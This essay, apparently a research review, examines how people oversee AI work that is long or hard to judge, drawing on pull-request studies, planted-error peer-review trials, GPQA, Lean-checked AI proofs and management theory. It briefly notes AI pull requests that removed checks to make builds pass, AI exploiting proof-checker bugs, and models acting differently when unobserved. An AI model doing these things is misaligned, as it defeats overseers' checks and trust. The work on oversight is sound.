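The typical pull request from an AI agent is about as long as a human one, so the findings on large changes don't directly apply to it. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) finds a median of 90 changed lines in 31,268 pull requests from agents and 88 in 6,135 from people. Maintainers merged 77% of the agents' pull requests and 83% of the humans'. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports a negligible difference in size, while *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) finds that agents change somewhat more lines in a similar number of files.

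The volume problem with AI-written code is therefore more likely to come from the number of changes than from the length of each one. Projects do merge larger agent-written changes less often, according to the studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). This may be because reviewers find more wrong with them, or because reviewers give up before reading them.

Projects often accept AI-written changes very quickly. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that, among merged changes meant to improve a program's performance, the median time from submission to merge was 0.03 hours (under two minutes) for agents and 2.65 hours for people. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 9.6% of agent pull requests and 2.9% of human ones were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment.

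Nobody can review much in two minutes, but the review may have happened before the pull request was opened. Project owners or members opened 44% of the agent pull requests and only 28% of the human ones. A developer who has read an agent's code in the editor before submitting it may have no reason to review it again. The records don't show whether the developer read the code.

Counts of missing reviews can mislead in the same way. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests had no recorded review. But in projects that also had human-written pull requests in the data, 71% of AI-written pull requests got a review, compared with 65% of human-written ones.

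Humans were the only reviewers of 8% of the reviewed AI-written pull requests and 25% of the reviewed human-written ones. When reviews by both humans and AI are included, a human took part in reviewing about 30% of all pull requests of each kind. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as "fix this" or "run the tests", compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments included brief ones like "looks good to me", so Duma and colleagues can't tell how carefully anyone read the code.

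Developers say they review AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, while 19% would block a human-written one. For AI-written changes, respondents were also less willing to treat test coverage as sufficient evidence and more likely to rely on their own reasoning through critical cases. These answers are hard to reconcile with two-minute merges, although the survey and the merge records cover different people.

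Eye-tracking suggests that reviewers look longer at code they believe an AI wrote. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners four short Python files written by humans, with parts labelled as AI-written. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it had the label, with the largest increase for more complex code. Their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers take to mean that they read labelled code no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone found them.

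Singh and colleagues measured whether reviewers accepted bad code. In their experiment, as Rahman, Alam and colleagues describe it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect. Making the code more complex led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Each developer judged a single revision instead of a long list of files, so this is some of the better evidence that difficulty alone raises the number of mistakes, though complex code also tends to take longer to read.

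### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests help with volume because they can check thousands of lines, but they only check what their writers thought to test. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real software issues and are scored with tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each change.

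METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's standards. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, so newer agents in normal use might do better.

These changes were short, so reviewers had little to read. Human solutions to the same issues averaged about 17 changed lines. The reviewers contributed knowledge of how the rest of the program works and of the project's standards for good code. The tests did not reflect that knowledge, and a reviewer from outside the project might lack it too.

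Maintainers also disagreed about what was good enough. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of these rejections may reflect standards that had changed over time, or the lack of the projects' usual automated checks. The maintainers still rated the human-written changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, which suggests that they mostly disagreed about minor details. METR allowed for the 68% acceptance rate when it estimated that half of the AI changes would fail.

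Knowledge of the project can also make a check very quick. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers gave for rejecting low-quality AI contributions. In some cases, someone had already fixed the problem, or an earlier pull request contained the same change. A maintainer may remember this at once, while an outsider would have to search for it. Other pull requests edited or removed the project's automated checks to make the build pass, so reviewers have good reason to look at changes to those checks as well as their results.

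Maintainers also make the opposite mistake and accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines AI-written fixes that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, while 9 produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Nearly half also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the accompanying tests didn't cover. The researchers could run the tests for 28 of the merged fixes on the original, slow code, and in 17 cases the tests passed there too, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had worked.

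A reviewer can't reliably tell from reading a change whether it will make the code run 20% faster. Running a benchmark before and after the change would settle most such cases, and that mostly requires computer time, not insight. A maintainer who merges a supposed speed-up that doesn't help may have been able to judge it but not have run the benchmark.

### Separating volume from difficulty

There is fairly good evidence that reviewers are less likely to catch a defect in a larger change. Fregnan and colleagues tested the same defect in different positions, and Baum and colleagues saw people miss a mistake they had just caught in a smaller change. Adding reviewers should help with misses of this kind. If each reviewer of a large change has a 35% chance of spotting the swapped arguments, and their lapses are independent, three reviewers together have a 73% chance, about the same as one reviewer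 on the small change. However, none of these experiments tested groups, and the misses may not be independent, since all the reviewers are likely to tire by the last file.

There is less evidence on depth, but it suggests that keeping changes short is not enough. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues failed to fix most silent defects in single functions, even though they had very little to read. The complexity experiment by Singh and colleagues also supports this. Limiting pull requests to 400 lines would not have helped in either case.

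A cleaner experiment could add 450 lines of routine renaming around Baum and colleagues' 31-line change. If reviewers then missed the swapped arguments more often, the extra length would be the cause. Another group could review a 31-line change with the swapped arguments replaced by a defect that only a specialist, such as an expert in concurrent programming, would recognise. Giving some reviewers in each group twice as long would show which kind of miss extra time can fix. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue and misplaced trust in AI-written changes, and such a study could include this comparison.

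Even this design is limited, because researchers can only plant defects they understand. Studies of real projects are limited in the same way, since a bug enters their data only after somebody has recognised it. Both kinds of study can therefore measure how often reviewers miss defects that someone else has recognised, but not how often defects go unnoticed by everyone.

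## Judging short work that is hard to understand

A scientific paper is short enough for a reviewer to read every line, so length alone can't explain the errors that reviewers miss. Medical researchers have planted errors in papers to measure how many go unnoticed, as software researchers do with code. In mathematics, a computer can now check whether each step of a proof is valid. This leaves people with less to check, but what remains can still be very hard.

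### Planted errors in medical papers

*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) reports a trial in which Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding who wrote the paper nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed the number of weaknesses they found. Having to sign should make a careless reviewer try harder, so this mildly suggests that lack of effort wasn't the main problem.

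*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial at the *BMJ* of whether training helps reviewers. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers, each about a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work. They chose subjects that apply to all areas of health care, so reviewers needed to know more about research methods than about any one specialty. A later analysis of the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper.

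The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are comparable, and if the assignment is biased, the comparison means little. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper pointed out this error, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejection did. Most medical reviewers presumably know why randomisation matters, so at least some of those who didn't mention the bias must have overlooked it.

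The number of errors a reviewer reports understates what the reviewer saw. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer who had received a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted. A journal needs only one good reason to reject a paper, so the reviewer's recommendation may be a fairer test. Reviewers did better on this test, though still not well. On the first paper, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in Schroter and colleagues' trial recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later dropped out.

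Even these figures probably overstate the reviewers' ability, because nine major errors give a reviewer nine chances to become suspicious. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is 95%. If the paper has only one major error, the chance is 29%. A capable AI system that seldom makes mistakes will produce work like the paper with one error.

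After reviewing the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group got no training. Two to three months later, the trained groups found 2.96 and 3.14 major errors in the second paper, and the control group found 2.13. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that trained reviewers took 117 minutes on average and untrained ones took 109. Training helped people find about 40% more major errors in only slightly more time, which suggests that they had learned, or remembered, what to look for.

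On the third paper, the trained groups' lead was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The trained reviewers did no worse than before, finding 3.18 and 3.37 errors, but the control group improved to 2.71, perhaps through practice or because that paper's errors were easier to find.

### Half an hour and the whole web

Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial chose how long to spend and mostly stopped at around two hours, so the trial can't show what a longer review would have achieved. GPQA (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives better evidence on whether time can replace expertise. Specialists wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning a web search shouldn't be enough to answer them.

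*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises human results in which highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% of questions right, despite spending more than 30 minutes on each on average with unrestricted web access. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified later.

Each question has four options, so pure guessing would give 25%. Someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score

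k + (1 − k)/4

On this simple model, the outsiders' score of 34% means they knew about 12% of the answers after half an hour with a search engine, while the experts' score of 65% means they knew about 53%.

That conclusion applies only to the time the outsiders had. With a month per question, some might have learned enough of the subject to answer, though by then they would have been partly trained in it. The gap between experts and outsiders is also larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because the question writers tried to make the answers hard to find by searching. The "Diamond" subset would exaggerate the gap further, since it keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. AI models have since outscored the human experts on this benchmark.

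Even an overseer who hired one of the experts would have got wrong answers to at least a quarter of the questions.

### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of Samuel Ferguson. The proof had around 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but that they couldn't certify all the computer calculations and had no energy to continue. The journal published a version of the proof in 2005.

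This case is at least as much an example of length as of depth, though it is often cited as a proof too deep to check. The referees were specialists who could follow the argument. Much of their remaining doubt was about calculations, which were so numerous that nobody could work through them by hand.

Hales wasn't satisfied with 99%, so in 2003 he started a project to rewrite the entire proof in a form that a computer could check line by line. He and some twenty collaborators finished it in 2014, using programs called proof checkers. A formal proof states the theorem and every step in a language in which each term has an exact definition. The checker's small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The kernel is as reliable on the last line as on the first, and checking the steps doesn't require understanding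 why the proof works.

A person still has to read the theorem. For the Kepler conjecture, the formal statement amounts to this. For every packing *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1,

|V ∩ B(0, r)| ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

*V* is a set of points at least 2 apart, so they can be the centres of non-overlapping spheres of radius 1. The left side counts the centres inside a large ball of radius *r*. Dividing that count by *r*³ gives roughly the share of the large ball that the spheres fill, and as *r* grows, the right side divided by *r*³ approaches π/√18, or about 74%. A mathematics student can confirm in an hour or two that this is what Kepler meant. Someone who trusts the kernel then doesn't need to check the 300 pages or the three gigabytes.

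### What a proof checker leaves to people

Formal checking took Hales's team eleven years, but AI systems now write formal proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with code for Lean, a widely used proof checker. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without formal proofs "could have issues". *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error.

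The post also explains why Lean code needs some checking by people. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*". In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, because Lean is designed to check proofs.

A mathematician who knows Lean would spot that mistake at once, but many statements are much longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's trusted library. An AI system has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and the definitions that matter to the statement take up around 5,600 lines. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed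 to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. A proof checker can therefore replace the job of judging a deep proof with that of reading long definitions, which may also require a specialist.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees the word "Lean" may assume that the checker has verified everything in the paper.

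How easy such a mismatch is to notice depends on its direction. If the formal statement claims too much, as in the Fermat example, it is probably false, in which case no proof of it will pass the checker. This is why the post calls the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement of the group classification is right. But if the formal statement claims too little, a valid proof will pass without revealing the mismatch. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A statement that covered only even numbers above 2 and below a million would be much easier to prove, and the checker would accept the proof.

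Running a proof checker can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, and checking it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker can also be faulty. Lean has had a soundness bug, the sort of fault that could let it accept a false theorem, and an AI system that games its tests might look for such a fault.

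### The theorem that was slightly too weak

OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory is an example of experts dealing with a statement that claimed too little. Physicists use this theory to describe the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The informal version is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a Lean version and took both to a committee of five specialists chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross.

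In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee was focusing on whether the definitions and the statement of the problem were the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof matched the informal one. The committee had not begun by reading the 1,147 pages. By 25 November, it had found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

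Douglas and colleagues write that for a problem like this, a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The difficulty here came almost entirely from depth. The part that needed judging was small compared with the proof, but a Lean expert who didn't know the physics would probably have approved the weaker theorem, however long they looked at it. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the proof builds on, which a proof checker can't detect either.

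The check took weeks, while the referees of Hales's Kepler proof worked for years and never finished. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those referees had to judge the argument itself. But it shows that a formal proof can remove much of a reviewer's work, provided that someone is qualified to do the rest.

### Believing a proof before understanding it

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the fewest edges one can follow between its two most distant corners. The conjecture is that the diameter is never more than some polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of sides. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) describes the disproof as machine-checked.

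Two specialists accepted proofs before studying them. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that OpenAI's solution to a problem he had partially solved in 2016 was correct, partly because there was "supposedly" a Lean version. Trusting a proof on this basis is usually reasonable, and it is safer when somebody has confirmed that the Lean code states the right theorem.

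People had used a proof checker on this family of problems before. In 2010 the mathematician Francisco Santos disproved the original Hirsch conjecture, which set a specific limit on a polytope's diameter, by constructing a polytope that exceeded it. Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023), in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, confirmed a counterexample by Santos and colleagues almost entirely by calculation. They wrote an algorithm that works out a polytope's corners, edges and diameter, proved it correct in the proof checker Coq, and ran it. The new counterexamples are too large for this method. Huiberts, citing an AI's answer, puts the smallest in dimension 10^(10^19), so a computer could never list their corners and can only check the argument about them.

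A Lean certificate doesn't show whether the result matters, and Huiberts needed expertise to judge that. The conjecture is important in theory because of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems such as how to route deliveries at the lowest cost. The method moves from corner to corner of a polytope, so if some polytopes have enormous diameters, the textbook version can't always be fast. But real software departs from the textbook version, for example by making small changes to the problem as it runs, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that one such change makes the method fast. Huiberts therefore thinks the disproof has limited practical relevance.

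Understanding may come later. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026), who led a public attempt to settle the conjecture in 2010, reports that a colleague is planning an online seminar to study the new results.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to show that they understand their papers before it accepts them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors must put their names to their submissions, make them public and submit no more than five. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and why the problem matters. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper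 for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

A good talk can make a paper less deep for the reviewer, who no longer has to work out the central idea alone. But it doesn't show that the proof is correct, since an author can explain a flawed idea clearly. The rule could also exclude a correct and important proof that no author can yet explain. That is sensible for a conference where people come to learn from each other, but it would be odd for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true.

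These rules are also a response to the volume of submissions. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Its committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers to give every paper one reader, though outside reviewers help. At 25 minutes each, the videos add nearly 700 hours of material, which is probably one reason why reviewers don't have to watch them. Each paper may be short and deep, but the total length of 1,665 papers also makes the committee's work harder.

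### Can an overseer simply hire an expert?

Depth depends on the reviewer, so one could argue that it is only another expense, which an organisation can meet by hiring experts or training its staff. The Yang–Mills committee is evidence for this, because five people had the right knowledge, others knew who they were, and the problem was important enough for them to spend weeks on it.

Training looks less promising, at least when it is brief. The workshop and the home-study package helped *BMJ* reviewers find about one more major error out of nine, and the effect was hard to detect by the third paper they reviewed. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four trials with 616 reviewers and finds that training, mentoring and feedback had no clear effect on the quality of reviews, though the trials' results varied a lot.

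The evidence on longer training conflicts. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics did better. But *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. According to the summary in *Peer Review*, no type of formal training or experience predicted who would review well. This suggests that a CV is a poor guide to who will catch a mistake, which makes it harder to hire people with good judgement. The study doesn't show that expertise is useless, because editors' ratings aren't a count of errors found and nearly all of these reviewers were already qualified to some degree.

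Experts also make mistakes on hard material. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju built from problems that researchers had solved but never published. Each would take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Astra's final score was 49 out of 50 and that it also found errors in several of the experts' own solutions. A grader who trusted those solutions could have marked correct answers as wrong. Still, the experts could apparently recognise their errors once Astra pointed them out, and for an overseer this ability may matter more than being able to solve the problem unaided.

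The supply of experts may also shrink. According to 虎嗅网, Raju has stopped taking on doctoral students, and physicists worry that young researchers will no longer build intuition by doing calculations. A whole profession would then face a version of Bainbridge's irony of automation, in which automating a task erodes the skills people need to oversee it.

Spending more on experts doesn't solve the problem when no one is qualified to judge the work. 虎嗅网 reports that some researchers have used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposed theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. The best physicists can check its algebra, and a proof checker might do that for them. But no experiment can currently test the theory, and no machine can determine whether it describes the real world.

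In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people judge work fairly well in mathematics, which has strong formal methods, and in experimental science, where ideas have to fit the data. Their record of reaching agreement is much worse in what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they mostly have to judge work by thinking about it. Some alignment research is of this kind, so hiring more experts to judge it may only produce more disagreement.

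Carlsmith is more hopeful about judging work at the level of the best human researchers than work far beyond it, because people who could in principle solve a problem themselves should be able to recognise a good solution. But Carlsmith cautions that researchers who judge a colleague's work also rely on knowing that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. They may have less reason to assume this of an AI system, in which case they need to judge the work itself more strictly.

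Carlsmith doubts that extra people or better procedures would be enough to judge work far beyond the reviewers' abilities. His example is a large team of ordinary online workers evaluating new work in string theory. Even if they split the task into small parts or listen to AI systems debate it, they seem badly placed to reach the right answer. The world's best string theorists might one day be in the same position when judging AI work.

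An overseer who can't judge a piece of work directly can still consider where it came from. Most people who trust a string theory textbook rely on the professors who wrote it and the reviewers who read it, rather than checking the equations themselves. Similarly, physicists who can't test an AI's theory of quantum gravity can measure how often the same model gets checkable calculations right. A good record is evidence for the theory, but it is weaker evidence if the model might behave differently when it detects that nobody can check its work.

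## How managers supervise long and specialised work

Managers often supervise people whose work they couldn't do themselves or don't have time to read. The main theories of how they do this differ on what makes supervision hard. One ranks jobs by time, while others are based on what the manager understands and can measure.

Two hypothetical jobs illustrate the difference between long and specialised work. In the first, a team of clerks spends nine months copying 200,000 handwritten land records into a database, and anyone who can read the handwriting can check an entry. In the second, a tax lawyer spends an afternoon writing a two-page opinion that a planned merger will be tax-free. The manager who asked for the opinion can read it in five minutes but knows no tax law.

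### Ranking jobs by how long mistakes stay hidden

In the 1950s Elliott Jaques was a consultant to Glacier Metals, a British maker of metal parts where disputes over pay differences kept recurring. He wanted a single measure of how much responsibility a job carries. Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969) set out his reasoning in *Measurement of Responsibility* and report their own trials of the method in Californian plants. Jaques reasoned that every job has a part that follows instructions, where a superior can easily tell whether the person complied, and a part left to the person's judgement. He couldn't measure the amount of judgement directly, so he measured how long the superior leaves the person alone to exercise it. He called this the time-span of discretion.

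In Jaques's original version, the time-span ends when slightly poor work has built up enough for the manager to notice. Laner and colleagues illustrate this with a clerk who should check 30 to 35 invoices a day but slows to 28 or 29. After two working weeks, the clerk has checked about 285 invoices instead of at least 300, and the manager may begin to notice. The manager needs another week or two to be sure, so the time-span is about four weeks.

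Nothing in this example is deep. The manager has to wait because some invoices take seconds and others an hour, so daily totals vary anyway. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 4. A clerk who falls 1.5 short each day is 15 short after ten days, when chance alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 13. After twenty days the clerk is 30 short, against a standard deviation of 18. The wait is roughly proportional to

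(σ/δ)²

where σ is the daily variation and δ the daily shortfall, so a shortfall half as large takes four times as long to detect. A long time-span may therefore mean only that the mistakes are small.

Jaques later simplified the method to use the planned finishing time of a job's longest task. In *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*, Ivanov, a supporter of Jaques, lists the levels of work that Jaques derived. The lowest covers tasks of one day to three months, and the next four end at one, two, five and ten years. Jaques held that people differ in how far ahead they can plan, and that each level demands a greater ability to handle complex information, so his method uses duration as a measure of depth.

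The two versions rank the tax lawyer's opinion differently. The opinion is due the same day, so finishing time puts it at the bottom of the scale. But a mistake might come to light only when the tax authority examines the merger three years later, which would put the opinion on the fourth level. For the land records, finishing time is the longer measure. If a manager assigns the whole archive as one task, its finishing time is nine months, but anyone who looked at a sample would notice careless copying within days.

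The original version comes closer to capturing how hard the opinion is to judge, but it measures delay, and a second tax lawyer might find the mistake that afternoon.

Jaques's evidence was mostly about rank and pay. Time-spans get longer towards the top of an organisation, and people in jobs with similar time-spans name similar amounts as fair pay, even in different industries. According to the publisher's description, Richardson's *Fair Pay and Work* found the same link between time-span and fair pay at the Honeywell Corporation. *Level of work and felt fair pay* (Carraher and Chait, 1999) found that the amount of work in a job, as Jaques defined it, predicted actual pay among 152 public employees.

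These studies measure what firms pay and what employees think firms should pay, not whether superiors judge work less accurately when its time-span is longer. Senior people have longer projects and higher salaries, so the two would rise together even if length had no effect on how hard the work is to judge. The four weeks in the invoice example do concern a manager's ability to notice poor work, but the figure is an illustration, not a measurement.

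Laner and colleagues also object that the later method depends on a single extreme value. Jaques credited one plant manager with tasks of up to five years, all of them in planning and development. In the manager's main work of running a plant, they found no task longer than a year and a half. An interviewer who forgot to ask about planning would therefore make the time-span 70% too short. Different analysts got different results for the same jobs, especially lower-level ones, where opinions about fair pay also varied most. Glacier's workers refused to let the method set their wages, though they may just have preferred to bargain.

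Despite these faults, Laner and colleagues considered the method valuable for managerial jobs, partly because it had no serious alternative. They thought future work should look for other dimensions of responsibility instead of measuring time more precisely.

### Understanding the work and measuring its result

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) argues that managers who understand how work produces its result can supervise behaviour, by checking that people take the right steps. If they can measure the result, they can reward people for outcomes. AI developers face a similar choice between process-based and outcome-based supervision in training.

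| | The manager understands how the work is done | The manager doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is measurable** | Supervise behaviour or outcomes (the Apollo moon programme) | Supervise outcomes (a fashion boutique) |
| **The result isn't measurable** | Supervise behaviour (a tin-can factory) | Rely on selection and shared values (a research laboratory) |

In the factory, anyone who sees the machines perform every step correctly knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the boutique's owner can measure sales, profits and markdowns. Apollo's managers could both specify every step and see whether the capsule came back. They had hundreds of controllers monitor the steps because they could not accept a single failure.

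The laboratory's managers have neither kind of evidence, because they can't specify the steps that lead to a discovery, and its value may take ten to fifty years to become clear. Ouchi argues that they therefore choose people whose long training has taught them the right values, and maintain customs, such as seminars and publication, that reward those values.

The table does not include the length of the work. A manager understands how to copy land records and can measure the result by checking a random sample. Checking 2,000 of the 200,000 entries at a minute each takes about 33 hours. If 2% of the checked entries are wrong, the manager knows the overall error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. An archive ten times as large would not need a larger sample for the same precision, though a sample will probably miss a single disastrous entry.

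The tax opinion belongs with the research laboratory if the manager knows no tax law. The manager can't follow the reasoning, and the result is years away or may never come, because the authority might not examine the merger. The manager therefore has to choose a lawyer with good qualifications and a good reputation. If the firm employs a senior tax lawyer to supervise, the opinion moves to the left-hand column. Both a job's depth and its place in the table depend on who supervises it.

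Selection and shared values are a weak safeguard against particular mistakes. Ouchi notes that evaluation under this arrangement is subtle and slow, so an organisation can go far wrong before anyone corrects it. The arrangement also works badly when staff change often. Shared values can encourage a lawyer to try to get the answer right, but an honest lawyer can try and still get it wrong.

Ouchi illustrates the framework with a company whose purchasing department had 22 employees and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. So few people could do this because they judged fair prices from competing bids, without studying how each manufacturer worked. The company's warehouse needed about 1,400 people. Comparing the two departments overstates the labour saved by using bids, since the warehouse staff also had to store and move the goods, but the example shows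 that a good measure of results can make a large volume of decisions manageable.

### Eisenhardt's test in 54 shops

Ouchi did not test the framework, but Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested part of it and combined it with agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one person gets another to act on their behalf. In this theory, a manager who can't see what employees do can buy that information through reports, accounts or extra layers of management. The manager can instead pay for results, but this exposes employees to bad luck, and they may want higher pay in return.

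In agency theory, the manager hasn't seen the worker's behaviour, whereas in Ouchi's framework the manager may have seen all of it and still not know whether it was right. More reports would help with the land records, where the obstacle is volume, but would do little for the tax opinion, which the manager has already read in full.

Eisenhardt approached all 95 specialty shops in a shopping centre near San Francisco and got usable answers from 54. The study classed a salary or hourly wage as behaviour control and any pay that included commission as outcome control. Eisenhardt predicted that shops would pay a salary or wage where selling was routine and commission where it was not. To measure how routine the selling was, the study combined how much service the shop gave, how much effort customers put into choosing, how many minutes a salesperson spent with each buyer, and how long the job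 took to learn.

Routine work was the strongest predictor of the pay plan. Shops were also more likely to pay a wage if managers could watch staff more easily, or if the shop belonged to a small business for which administering commissions was expensive. The risk to employees mattered least. A model combining these factors explained 49% of the variation in pay plans and classified 45 of the 54 shops correctly (83%). Guessing that every shop paid a wage would have been right for 33 (61%). Eisenhardt fitted the model to the same shops it classified, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

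The study supports the idea that firms match supervision to the task, but it doesn't separate length from depth. Minutes per customer measures length, and time to learn the job is closer to depth. Eisenhardt also left out selection and shared values, the arrangement most relevant to specialist work, because shop staff changed often and employers didn't choose them rigorously.

Eisenhardt also did not measure whether managers could tell good selling from bad. A firm's arrangement may be the cheapest available and still let many mistakes through. So the shops' choices may not be a reliable guide to how well managers catch mistakes, even if retailing is competitive enough that wasteful arrangements don't last.

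It is also unclear whether firms treat the two kinds of supervision as alternatives. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and concluded that supervising behaviour and measuring output don't substitute for each other. Eisenhardt found that shops where commissions were expensive supervised their staff more closely, which suggests that the two do substitute for each other.

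### When pay rewards only part of the job

Measuring results causes a new problem when the measure covers only some of what matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employee who divides effort between several tasks. With two tasks, a simple version of the employee's payoff is

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − risk

Here t₁ and t₂ are the effort spent on each task, α₁ and α₂ are the rates of pay for measured performance, and β is a fixed wage. C is the personal cost of the total effort, and the last term is the cost of an uncertain income.

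An hour of effort is equally burdensome to the employee on either task, so the employee puts all their effort into the task with the higher rate. If the employer can't measure the second task, its rate, α₂, is zero, and any positive α₁ leads the employee to work only on the first. An employer who needs both tasks done may then do best to set α₁ to zero as well and pay only the fixed wage. This assumes that people will do some work without a reward for each piece of it.

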